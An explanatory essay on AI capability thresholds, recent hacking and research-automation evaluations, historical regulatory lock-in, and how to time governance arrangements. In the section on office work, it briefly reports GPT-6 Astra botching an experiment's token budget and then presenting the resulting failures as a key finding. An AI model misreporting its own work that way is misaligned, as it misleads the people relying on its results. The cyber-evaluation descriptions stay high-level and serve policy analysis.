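# Which AI governance arrangements must exist before capability thresholds are crossed

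## What capability thresholds are and which ones AI has already crossed

AI governance arrangements are the institutions, inspection systems, legal powers and binding promises that govern how companies and states build and use AI. Many of them depend on a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability at which extra safeguards or restrictions should apply. For example, a company might promise to tighten its security before it releases any model that could help an amateur make a weapon. Some arrangements work only if governments or companies set them up before AI passes a threshold, so it matters which thresholds AI has already passed.

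A general-purpose AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers and a set of instructions for calculating with them. Developers find the numbers through training, in which software runs the model on enormous amounts of text and on practice tasks, measures how far the output falls short, and slightly adjusts the numbers to improve it. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are an ordinary computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

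Inference means running a trained model, without changing its weights, to answer a request or, when the model works as an agent, to take a series of actions on a computer. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In December 2026 the leaders are OpenAI, whose newest models include GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra; Anthropic, whose Claude models include Opus, Fable and Mythos; and Google, with Gemini 4.

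### Compute, capability and risk

A threshold can be based on how much computation it took to train a model, what the model can do, or how much harm it is likely to cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how these relate.

A compute threshold is a set number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations and classes general-purpose models above it as posing systemic risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the models and the machines that hold them. A US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold ten times higher and required companies to notify the government.

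A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy that names these thresholds and the safeguards due at each. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

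A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no frontier AI developer that appeared to have a clear limit of this kind.

Training compute is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before a training run starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. Risk is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI, partly because it depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to do harm, whether they can get access, and how well society has prepared. Capability is easier to estimate than risk and a better guide to danger than compute. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to decide first how much risk is tolerable, then trace how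 capabilities could lead to harm and find the level of capability at which risk would pass that limit. Companies would base their decisions on that level and use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Compute becomes less useful even for this as developers get more capability from the same amount of it.

"Capability threshold" has two meanings, and whether AI has crossed one can depend on which is used. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined the term for its 166 expert respondents as a pairing of model capabilities with adequate safeguards, and noted that other people mean the capability alone. Under the first definition, a developer with good enough safeguards has not exceeded the threshold. Under the second, a model crosses the threshold as soon as it has the capability, and safeguards are a response. The second definition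 is better suited to asking what had to exist beforehand. The experts broadly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that companies should not set them alone. Companies wrote all the hacking and biology thresholds discussed below for themselves.

### One threshold for each field

Each field has its own "exceeds human expertise" threshold, and models reach these thresholds in no fixed order. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model's scores on the indices of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record, and 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

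Even within one field, the phrase doesn't specify whether the experts are average professionals or the best in the world, whether the model must succeed every time or once in ten attempts, or how much inference it may use. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, for each attempt at a simulated cyberattack. Results were still improving at that limit, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A test with a low token limit can therefore place a model below a threshold that the same model would pass with more tokens.

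### Where AI stands in December 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI overtaking experts. When Epoch AI opened Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath problem set, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as the newsletter Latent Space reported at the launch. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

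AI can overtake human experts in a field without triggering any safeguard, because the field may have no written threshold. The first three safety frameworks, which Koessler and colleagues reviewed in 2024, dealt mainly with weapons, hacking, persuasion and autonomy, and did not list mathematics. AI can also cross a written threshold in a field where the best humans are still ahead.

Hacking may be an example of the latter. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The target was easy because the network was weakly defended, nobody was monitoring it, and the model faced no penalty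 for setting off alarms. AISI said at the time that it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the simulation.

AISI then built harder networks. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no weak path built in for models to find. AISI published the results on December 1, 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, with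 medians of 42.6 hours and $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three ways the test favoured the models: AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start. Because the safeguards were off, the result is weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released product, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also notes. But a capability threshold concerns what the model can do, so switching the safeguards off is the right way to test for it.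 The absence of defenders and the head start are more serious limitations, because they leave open how the models would fare against a company that actively defends its network.

Even so, AISI judged that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its Critical threshold. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the challenges in the "Hard" category, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none in the "Elite" category. The Elite result probably doesn't contradict AISI's judgment, because OpenAI's definition joins two criteria with "or". Irregular's challenges measure how well a model finds unknown flaws in real products, while Zero Energy measures how well it carries out a whole attack from a general goal. A model that does well at whole attacks can therefore be Critical even if it can't break into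 the toughest products.

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden jump in advance. If he is right, there may be little warning before a model crosses the higher threshold.

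Progress in automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little human help, could bring every other capability threshold closer. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Anthropic published a different measure in September, estimating from ratings by its own models that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

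These two numbers measure different things, so they can't be averaged or compared directly. OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that its staff chose to give to agents, and they presumably chose tasks with some hope of success. Anthropic's is a share of the company's research and development, and humans supervised all of it. Both numbers rose steeply within months, though people are still in charge of the research at both companies. OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it meets that date, any governance arrangements that must exist before automated research need to be in place within about fifteen months.

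### Work that AI still does below professional standard

These same models still fall short on much ordinary office work. Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own working week and graded the output by hand, as it would an employee's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of what the standard required, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general capability index.

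*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round in October, which used 11 tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The leaders then, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. But Epoch AI had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time.

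AI agents also still fail at most freelance work, but they are improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation or data analysis, well enough for a paying client to accept. When the index first appeared, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

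Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones that call for judgement. That may be why AI has gained some dangerous abilities before more mundane ones. There is a clear test of whether a proof is valid or an attacker controls a network, but not of whether a chart is good or a research plan is sensible. Officials would be wrong to wait until AI replaces ordinary professionals before treating the thresholds as urgent.

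AI has already crossed the threshold for hacking and Anthropic's lower threshold in biology, so the question there is what governments and companies can still add. That depends partly on who holds the model's weights. OpenAI has not published the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra, so it can still refuse requests, watch for misuse and tighten access. Developers of open-weight models give up that control because anyone can download the weights. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra will be free to download around the middle of 2027.

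## How rules for earlier technologies became hard to change

Governments have often tried to add rules after a technology had already spread. Sometimes they succeeded, usually after a disaster, and sometimes they never did. Much of the difficulty comes from path dependence, the way early choices make some later choices easier and others harder or impossible. An early choice is locked in when changing it has become very difficult or impossible.

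### How a choice becomes locked in

The standard example is the typewriter keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the Milwaukee printer Christopher Sholes spent about six years rearranging the keys of his machine so that the metal letter bars would jam less often. Mechanics at the Remington arms company more or less finished the QWERTY layout in 1873. Switching would have been cheap around 1880, because the United States had perhaps 5,000 machines with that layout and rival makers soon offered designs that avoided the jamming, some with more sensible layouts.

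Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and people learned it on Remington's QWERTY layout. Employers bought the machines that typists knew, and new typists learned the layout that employers had. A manufacturer could change its keys cheaply but a typist had to retrain, so other manufacturers adopted QWERTY. By the mid-1890s the industry had locked in the layout, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

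The underlying pattern is increasing returns, the economists' term for an option becoming more attractive as more people choose it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that, under increasing returns, small early accidents can lock an economy into an inferior technology. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998), which is critical of the idea, reprints Arthur's numerical example. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. The first user picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever picks B. With 100 users, A is worth 20 to each, but B would have been worth 34.

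If a government prefers B, a subsidy of just over 6 would persuade the first user to choose it. Once 100 people use A, persuading one person to try B takes a subsidy of more than 16, and that person would be B's only user. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) compares this with an island where all drivers have settled on one side of the road, so paying individual drivers to change sides would achieve nothing.

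A government can still order everyone to switch at once, as Sweden did one morning in September 1967, when traffic moved from the left side of the road to the right. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) gives Britain's move to metric units as another example. He warns that such orders work mainly when switching takes little money or effort and the only difficulty is getting everyone to do it at the same time.

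Pierson also uses the example of an urn to show why early events matter most. The urn starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw shifts the mix by 17 percentage points, and the hundredth shifts it by less than one. The share of each colour eventually settles, but nobody can predict at what level.

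### What keeps a rule in place

Rules become hard to change in much the same way as keyboard layouts, because companies and officials train staff, build systems and write contracts to fit them. Pierson points out that these investments continue to bring benefits for as long as the rule stays, so they still matter, even though economists usually advise people to ignore money they can't get back. A new rule would need new investments before it brought any benefit.

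People also adapt their habits and plans to a rule, even a bad one. The economic historian Douglass North, whom Pierson cites, observed that if institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates.

Some of those who adapt to a rule come to defend it. Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Companies such as Facebook and YouTube grew up under that protection and had a strong interest in keeping it. Congress narrowed it only once in its first 25 years, in 2018. AI companies also lobby over the rules that will apply to them.

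Exemptions are a more deliberate kind of lock-in. Legislators often reduce opposition to a new law by exempting products that companies already sell. But this leaves the largest group of products outside the law and gives their makers a reason to oppose extending it later. It can also protect harmful old products from competition with safer new ones, which must pass tests that the old ones never faced.

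Pierson argues that all this is harder to undo in politics than in business. Government agencies rarely have competitors, so a badly designed one usually doesn't lose customers the way a badly run company does. Politicians who make a change also bear the burden now, while the benefit arrives under their successors. In 1981 President Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, declined to spend "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem" when an adviser raised the long-term finances of Social Security, the US state pension. Lawmakers also often make laws hard to repeal on purpose, because their opponents may win the next election.

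Good rules also become harder to remove once people have built on them, which is a reason to adopt safeguards early. The next president revoked the US executive order on AI of October 2023 after fifteen months, before people had time to build on it.

### Whether costly lock-in is common

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis say they think economists have made too much of lock-in. An early choice can persist without doing harm, or it can turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. Policy could have prevented the damage only if people knew of a better option that was worth its cost and still failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis believe this is rare in markets, because people can profit from correcting such mistakes. In Arthur's example, the owner of technology B could sell it cheaply to the first users and recover the loss later.

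Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the evidence about keyboards. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on a rival layout, designed by August Dvorak, paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found that Dvorak himself, then a lieutenant commander, had supervised the experiments, which they describe as rigged. Other studies found that his layout had little or no advantage. In video recording, Sony's Beta format had a two-year head start, yet buyers moved to VHS, which could record for longer.

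So the keyboard shows how a standard takes hold, but it is poor evidence that the standard was a costly mistake. Railways support a position in between. According to a review of Douglas Puffert's history of track gauges, quoted in Klein's *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (2010), railway builders lacked perfect foresight but understood that an early lead would reinforce itself, and they tried to lock in the gauge they preferred. David, answering his critics, accepted that the cost of lock-in is difficult to measure, because measuring it means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

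Liebowitz and Margolis concede that their objection is much weaker for laws than for products, and they are less confident that laws escape lock-in. Nobody can own a better law and get rich by selling it, and people who live under a bad government usually can't pay it to leave.

The distinction between foreseeable and unforeseeable mistakes is still useful for AI. Frontier developers have named many of the dangerous capabilities in advance, along with the safeguards that should accompany them. If one of those safeguards is missing when a model crosses the relevant capability threshold, it will be hard to argue that the mistake was unforeseeable.

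### Collingridge's dilemma

Acting early also has a drawback, because people know less. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that society can still change a technology while it is young, but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his next point: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

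Collingridge still thought control was possible. He advised governments to keep several technical options open, to choose technologies that tolerate mistakes, and to prefer many small units to a few very large ones. The last piece of advice suits AI badly because, although small producers are easier to replace, a few large ones are easier to inspect.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, finds that over some forty years of regulation governments did better than the dilemma predicts. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before regulators began to reduce their emissions, but the pollutants were familiar and regulators eventually wrote adequate rules. Nuclear power stations and airlines are complex and can fail catastrophically, yet they have good safety records, partly because competent organisations run them with several layers of protection. In the 1970s,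 biologists paused early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms while experts assessed the danger. The pause was practical because there were few researchers and they mostly depended on public money.

Regulators had more trouble when a technology caused harm in a way nobody had known about, as when refrigerant gases damaged the ozone layer. They also struggled when the harm depended on how people responded to a technology, or when the technology had no clear boundary. The article puts AI in this last group. That fits how people use AI, but it fits how companies make it less well, because only a few companies train frontier models. Training should therefore be easier to regulate than use.

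According to the article, letting rules lag behind a technology and catch up later works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

### Medicines

The US drug law of 1906 punished false labels and adulterated ingredients but let companies sell medicines without testing them. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and shipped 240 gallons without testing it for toxicity, according to FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*. More than 100 people died. As The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains, the company had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs containing alcohol.

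The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been asking for a stronger law since Franklin Roosevelt's election. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, lists its requests, including clearer rights to inspect factories. The bill had stalled in Congress. After the deaths, legislators added a requirement that companies show a drug is safe before selling it, and Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938. A weakness of the law was that a drug was approved automatically if the FDA did not act on its application in time.

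The next disaster was thalidomide, a sleeping pill that caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe, according to the FDA chronology *Time Line*. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the US market by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for more evidence. The 1938 law, passed after an earlier disaster, thus protected Americans from most of the harm. The news still led Congress to require in 1962 that companies prove a drug worked and that the FDA explicitly approve it. Thousands of drugs were already on sale without such proof, so in 1966 the FDA commissioned a review of 4,000 that it had approved on safety alone.

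Officials can recall a medicine, and they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons of elixir. Nobody could do the same with an AI model whose weights people have already downloaded.

### Industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but it let about 62,000 existing ones stay on the market without review. To restrict any of these, the EPA had to prove an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on nearly all uses of asbestos, a known cause of cancer, but a court threw out most of the ban in 1991. In the Act's first forty years, the EPA restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

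Congress reformed the law in 2016 after states had begun passing their own rules and manufacturers had come to prefer one national law. No single disaster prompted the change. Congress dropped the "least burdensome" test and told the EPA to keep at least 20 evaluations of existing chemicals under way at any time, each of which takes about three years. At that pace, evaluating the roughly 40,000 chemicals in commercial use would take some 6,000 years, although many won't need a full evaluation. The EPA finally banned the last type of asbestos still in use in 2024.

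AI laws can avoid this by setting a deadline for old products instead of exempting them. The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 two years to comply. An exemption might also matter less for AI, because companies retire most models within a few years, although downloaded copies remain. The bigger difference is that chemicals like asbestos do their damage over decades, so fixing the law was still worthwhile even though it took a long time.

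### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946, eleven months after the first nuclear test, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. It tested its own bomb in August 1949, and after that neither side would have handed its weapons programme to an outside body.

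The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was less ambitious. It accepted the five countries that already had nuclear weapons, in effect another exemption for what already existed. The other members promised not to build any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. In practice the inspectors mostly checked what governments declared. Iraq, a member, ran a nuclear weapons programme at undeclared sites, and inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, wider access and the right to take environmental samples. Each country chooses whether to accept the protocol, and more than 140 have, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

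The International Atomic Energy Agency could extend its inspections because it had employed inspectors for decades, and because nuclear material is scarce, hard to make and likely to leave physical traces. Luck also played a part, since Iraq lost a war over Kuwait before it had finished a bomb. AI has no comparable inspectorate, and someone can copy a model without leaving anything for an outside inspector to find.

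### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors, but Western governments signed anyway, partly because they saw little military use for biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

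The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Treaty members began negotiating an inspection system in 1995. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing military and commercial secrets. Members have not agreed on an inspection system since.

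Biological weapons are probably the closest of the older cases to AI. The START treaties let American and Russian inspectors count missiles, but biological weapons are harder to inspect for because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons. Similarly, a model that finds software flaws can help either a defender or an attacker. A stolen culture, like a stolen model, can be multiplied at little cost. The comparison does not hold for training a frontier model, which takes a large data centre that is much harder to hide than a laboratory.

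### The internet

The internet's communication rules became harder to change as the network grew. On January 1, 1983, the managers of the ARPANET, the US military research network that became the internet, made its computers switch to a new set of rules. The network had only a few hundred computers, and one department paid for it. In 1995 engineers published another new version, IPv6, because the internet was going to run out of addresses, but nobody could order the switch. Network operators found ways to share the old addresses, which made the change less urgent, and thirty years later about half of Google's users still connected with the old version.

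The early email rules also let a sender give a false address. Engineers later designed checks, but for years operators were free to ignore them. Large companies had more success getting others to adopt the checks. In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use such checks if they wanted their email delivered.

Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, uses the internet to illustrate Collingridge's dilemma, since few people thirty years ago could have foreseen its role in spreading disinformation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites the internet as evidence that early design and governance choices can have lasting effects, and recommends assessing risks before making such choices.

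A company that keeps its model's weights private has even more control than the ARPANET's managers had, while one that publishes them is in a position closer to that of the engineers who designed IPv6.

### Why some rules came late and others never came

| Missing rule | Delay | Who had to agree | What led to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that drugs are safe | 32 years (1906–1938) | Congress and the president | Deaths from the elixir |
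| Proof that drugs work | 56 years (1906–1962) | Congress and the president | Thalidomide in Europe |
| Routine review of existing chemicals | 40 years (1976–2016) | Congress and the president | State laws, which industry wanted to replace |
| Wider nuclear inspections | 29 years (1968–1997) | The agency's board, then each country for itself | Iraq's secret programme |
| International ownership of nuclear technology | Never (proposed 1946) | The United States and the Soviet Union | – |
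| Inspections for biological weapons | Never (treaty signed 1972) | The countries open to inspection | – |

The cases differ most clearly in who had to agree. Congress could impose the drug and chemical rules on companies that opposed them, but the Soviet Union could refuse inspection. The Additional Protocol falls between these cases, and a country that wants to hide something can decline to sign it.

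Rules were also easier to change when everyone could see the harm and agree on its cause. Doctors traced the elixir deaths to one product within weeks, but the Soviet government hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak for more than a decade. The successful reforms also extended something that already existed. In 1938 Congress had an agency to strengthen and a bill to amend, and in 1997 the nuclear inspectors already had an organisation and needed only wider powers.

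On these grounds, a national rule for AI companies has a fair chance of being added late, while an international inspection system has a much poorer chance. But AI is advancing faster than any of the older technologies did. Congress took about eight months after the first elixir deaths to pass the 1938 law, even though it already had a bill to work from. In 2026, AI systems went from completing the British AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network to breaking into its hardest one in about the same time.

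Repairing rules late also depends on governments having enough time and authority left to act after the first disaster. The elixir, thalidomide and the Sverdlovsk leak all harmed a limited number of people. A pandemic started with AI's help might kill millions before any legislature met, so safeguards against it have to be in place beforehand. Governments can still learn from accidents, as they did with medicines, when a faulty AI product harms a few people and its maker can withdraw it.

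## How to decide whether an arrangement can wait

The United States could start requiring tests for medicines decades late, but nobody could establish international control of nuclear weapons once two rivals had them. Whether a new arrangement for AI can wait depends on four questions, three of them about time.

### Four questions

1. How long is the lead time (L), the time from deciding on the arrangement to having it work?
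2. When might AI cross the capability threshold that makes the arrangement necessary (T)?
3. Is there an earlier closing date (C), after which nobody could make the arrangement work?
4. Can people undo the harm done in the meantime?

Where people can't undo the harm, work must start by whichever of T and C comes first, minus the lead time:

latest start = min(T, C) − L

Suppose an inspectorate takes two years to build and AI will cross the threshold in June 2030, but by June 2029 too many people will own the equipment for inspectors to keep track of it. Work on the inspectorate then has to start by June 2027, three years before the threshold.

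If people can undo the harm, T can be ignored and only the closing date matters. If there is also no closing date, the arrangement can wait. Refund rules for faulty AI products probably meet both conditions.

Lead times are usually longer than they first appear. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules and found that its most important requirements, including outside audits and tests for severe risks, relied on methods that did not exist yet. Setting an earlier deadline doesn't produce those methods. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Companies can probably hire auditors by then, but someone still has to work out how to audit a frontier model, and the lead time runs until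 the audits work.

Each arrangement also has its own T. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tying safety and security policies to demonstrated capabilities, while continuing to support research and train experts regardless of beliefs about timing. A demonstration is a good time to activate an existing arrangement, but building one should start earlier, because AI has usually crossed the threshold by the time a capability is demonstrated. The paper similarly argues that mass unemployment could come so suddenly that governments would need a system for helping displaced workers beforehand.

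An arrangement's closing date often depends on events that have little to do with the arrangement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the most critical mechanisms for monitoring AI through its chips will take six to eight years or more. Work begun in January 2027 would therefore end between 2033 and 2035, or later. Governments can insist on such mechanisms only while a few manufacturers in allied countries make nearly all the advanced chips, and that concentration is starting to weaken. The paper concludes that the work might still finish in time, but with essentially no margin for delay.

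People can often undo a harm only in part. Money can replace lost wages, but not the years out of work. When in doubt, it is safer to treat the harm as permanent, because the worst result of being wrong is having acted earlier than necessary.

### An example with dates

The draft SAFE AI Act would set federal safety requirements for frontier developers. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, those measures would apply from January 1, 2029. If OpenAI built an automated AI researcher in March 2028, its target date, the measures would take effect nine to ten months later.

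Counting back from March 1, 2028 gives September 1, 2026 as the latest date for enactment. On November 19, eleven weeks after that deadline, the bill's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published only an outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). More generally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

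The bill would let the Commerce Secretary order a company to halt a dangerous model almost as soon as it became law, so enactment in July 2027 would leave about eight months to spare. But the Secretary would need good evidence to use that power, and many of the provisions that would supply that evidence probably fall under the 18-month delay.

An arrangement can still be useful if it misses its latest start date. Congress could shorten the lead time by making a law apply eight months after enactment instead of 18, so that a law enacted on July 1, 2027 would apply from March 1, 2028. Officials could hire staff and develop tests before the bill passes. OpenAI's date is an ambition that it may miss, and the company has said it will slow down or stop if it can't make its systems safe enough. An arrangement that comes too late for one threshold may also be in time for the next.

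### When the dates are uncertain

Nobody knows T exactly. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 20% chance of crossing some threshold by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. Suppose also that the arrangement takes two years to build.

| Work starts | Arrangement works from | Chance that AI crosses the threshold first |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | January 2028 | 20% |
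| January 2027 | January 2029 | 50% |
| January 2028 | January 2030 | 65% |

The last figure assumes that the odds rise evenly through 2029 and 2030. A government that plans around the middle forecast and starts in January 2027 has an even chance of finishing in time. Starting a year later raises the chance of being late by 15 percentage points. A government willing to accept only a one-in-five chance of being late should have started in January 2026.

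An uncertain closing date makes the odds worse. If C has the same odds as T but is independent of it, there is a 25% chance that neither date has passed by the end of 2028, so work begun in January 2027 would have a 75% chance of finishing late. The two dates are probably linked, because faster AI progress would bring both closer, which would put the chance of finishing late between 50% and 75%.

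These odds also leave a 20% chance that AI will not have crossed the threshold by the end of 2030. An arrangement ready in 2029 might then go unused for years, or turn out to suit a kind of AI that nobody builds. Whether to take that risk depends on what the arrangement costs and how much people would learn by waiting.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) analysed the value of learning before making an irreversible choice, such as whether to develop a wilderness. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Being able to decide later, with better information, has its own value, which these economists called option value or quasi-option value.

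For example, suppose a dam would bring in $100 million but permanently destroy a valley. There is a 40% chance that the valley is worth $200 million and a 60% chance that it is worth nothing, so it is worth $80 million on average. If the government had to decide now, it would do better to build the dam. But if a survey will soon reveal the valley's true value, the government can wait, then keep the valley if it is valuable and build the dam if it isn't. That is worth $140 million on average (40% of $200 million plus 60% of $100 million), which is $40 million more than building now. The option to decide later is therefore worth $40 million, and the government should wait unless the delay costs more than that.

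Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument. People who fear AI can say that releasing a model is irreversible, and people who fear regulation can say the same of passing a bad law. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, for instance when a company has to buy equipment that has only one use, and so can the loss of benefits that people give up. The argument most clearly supports measures that leave both choices open.

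Whether an arrangement can wait also depends on how fast people are learning. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) examines this for climate policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. AI fits neither case neatly, because researchers are learning fast but the technology is also changing fast.

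Hanemann points out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that Arrow and Fisher also assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption fits AI poorly, because much of what people know about dangerous models comes from building and testing them. A government that bans all development, or waits without testing anything, may learn little. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, points out that uncertainty can also justify spending a limited amount on learning before making a large commitment. It cautions that an option is real only if its holder has a credible right to use it and a meaningful decision to make later. By that standard, an agency that can test models but has no legal power to act on the results doesn't have much of an option.

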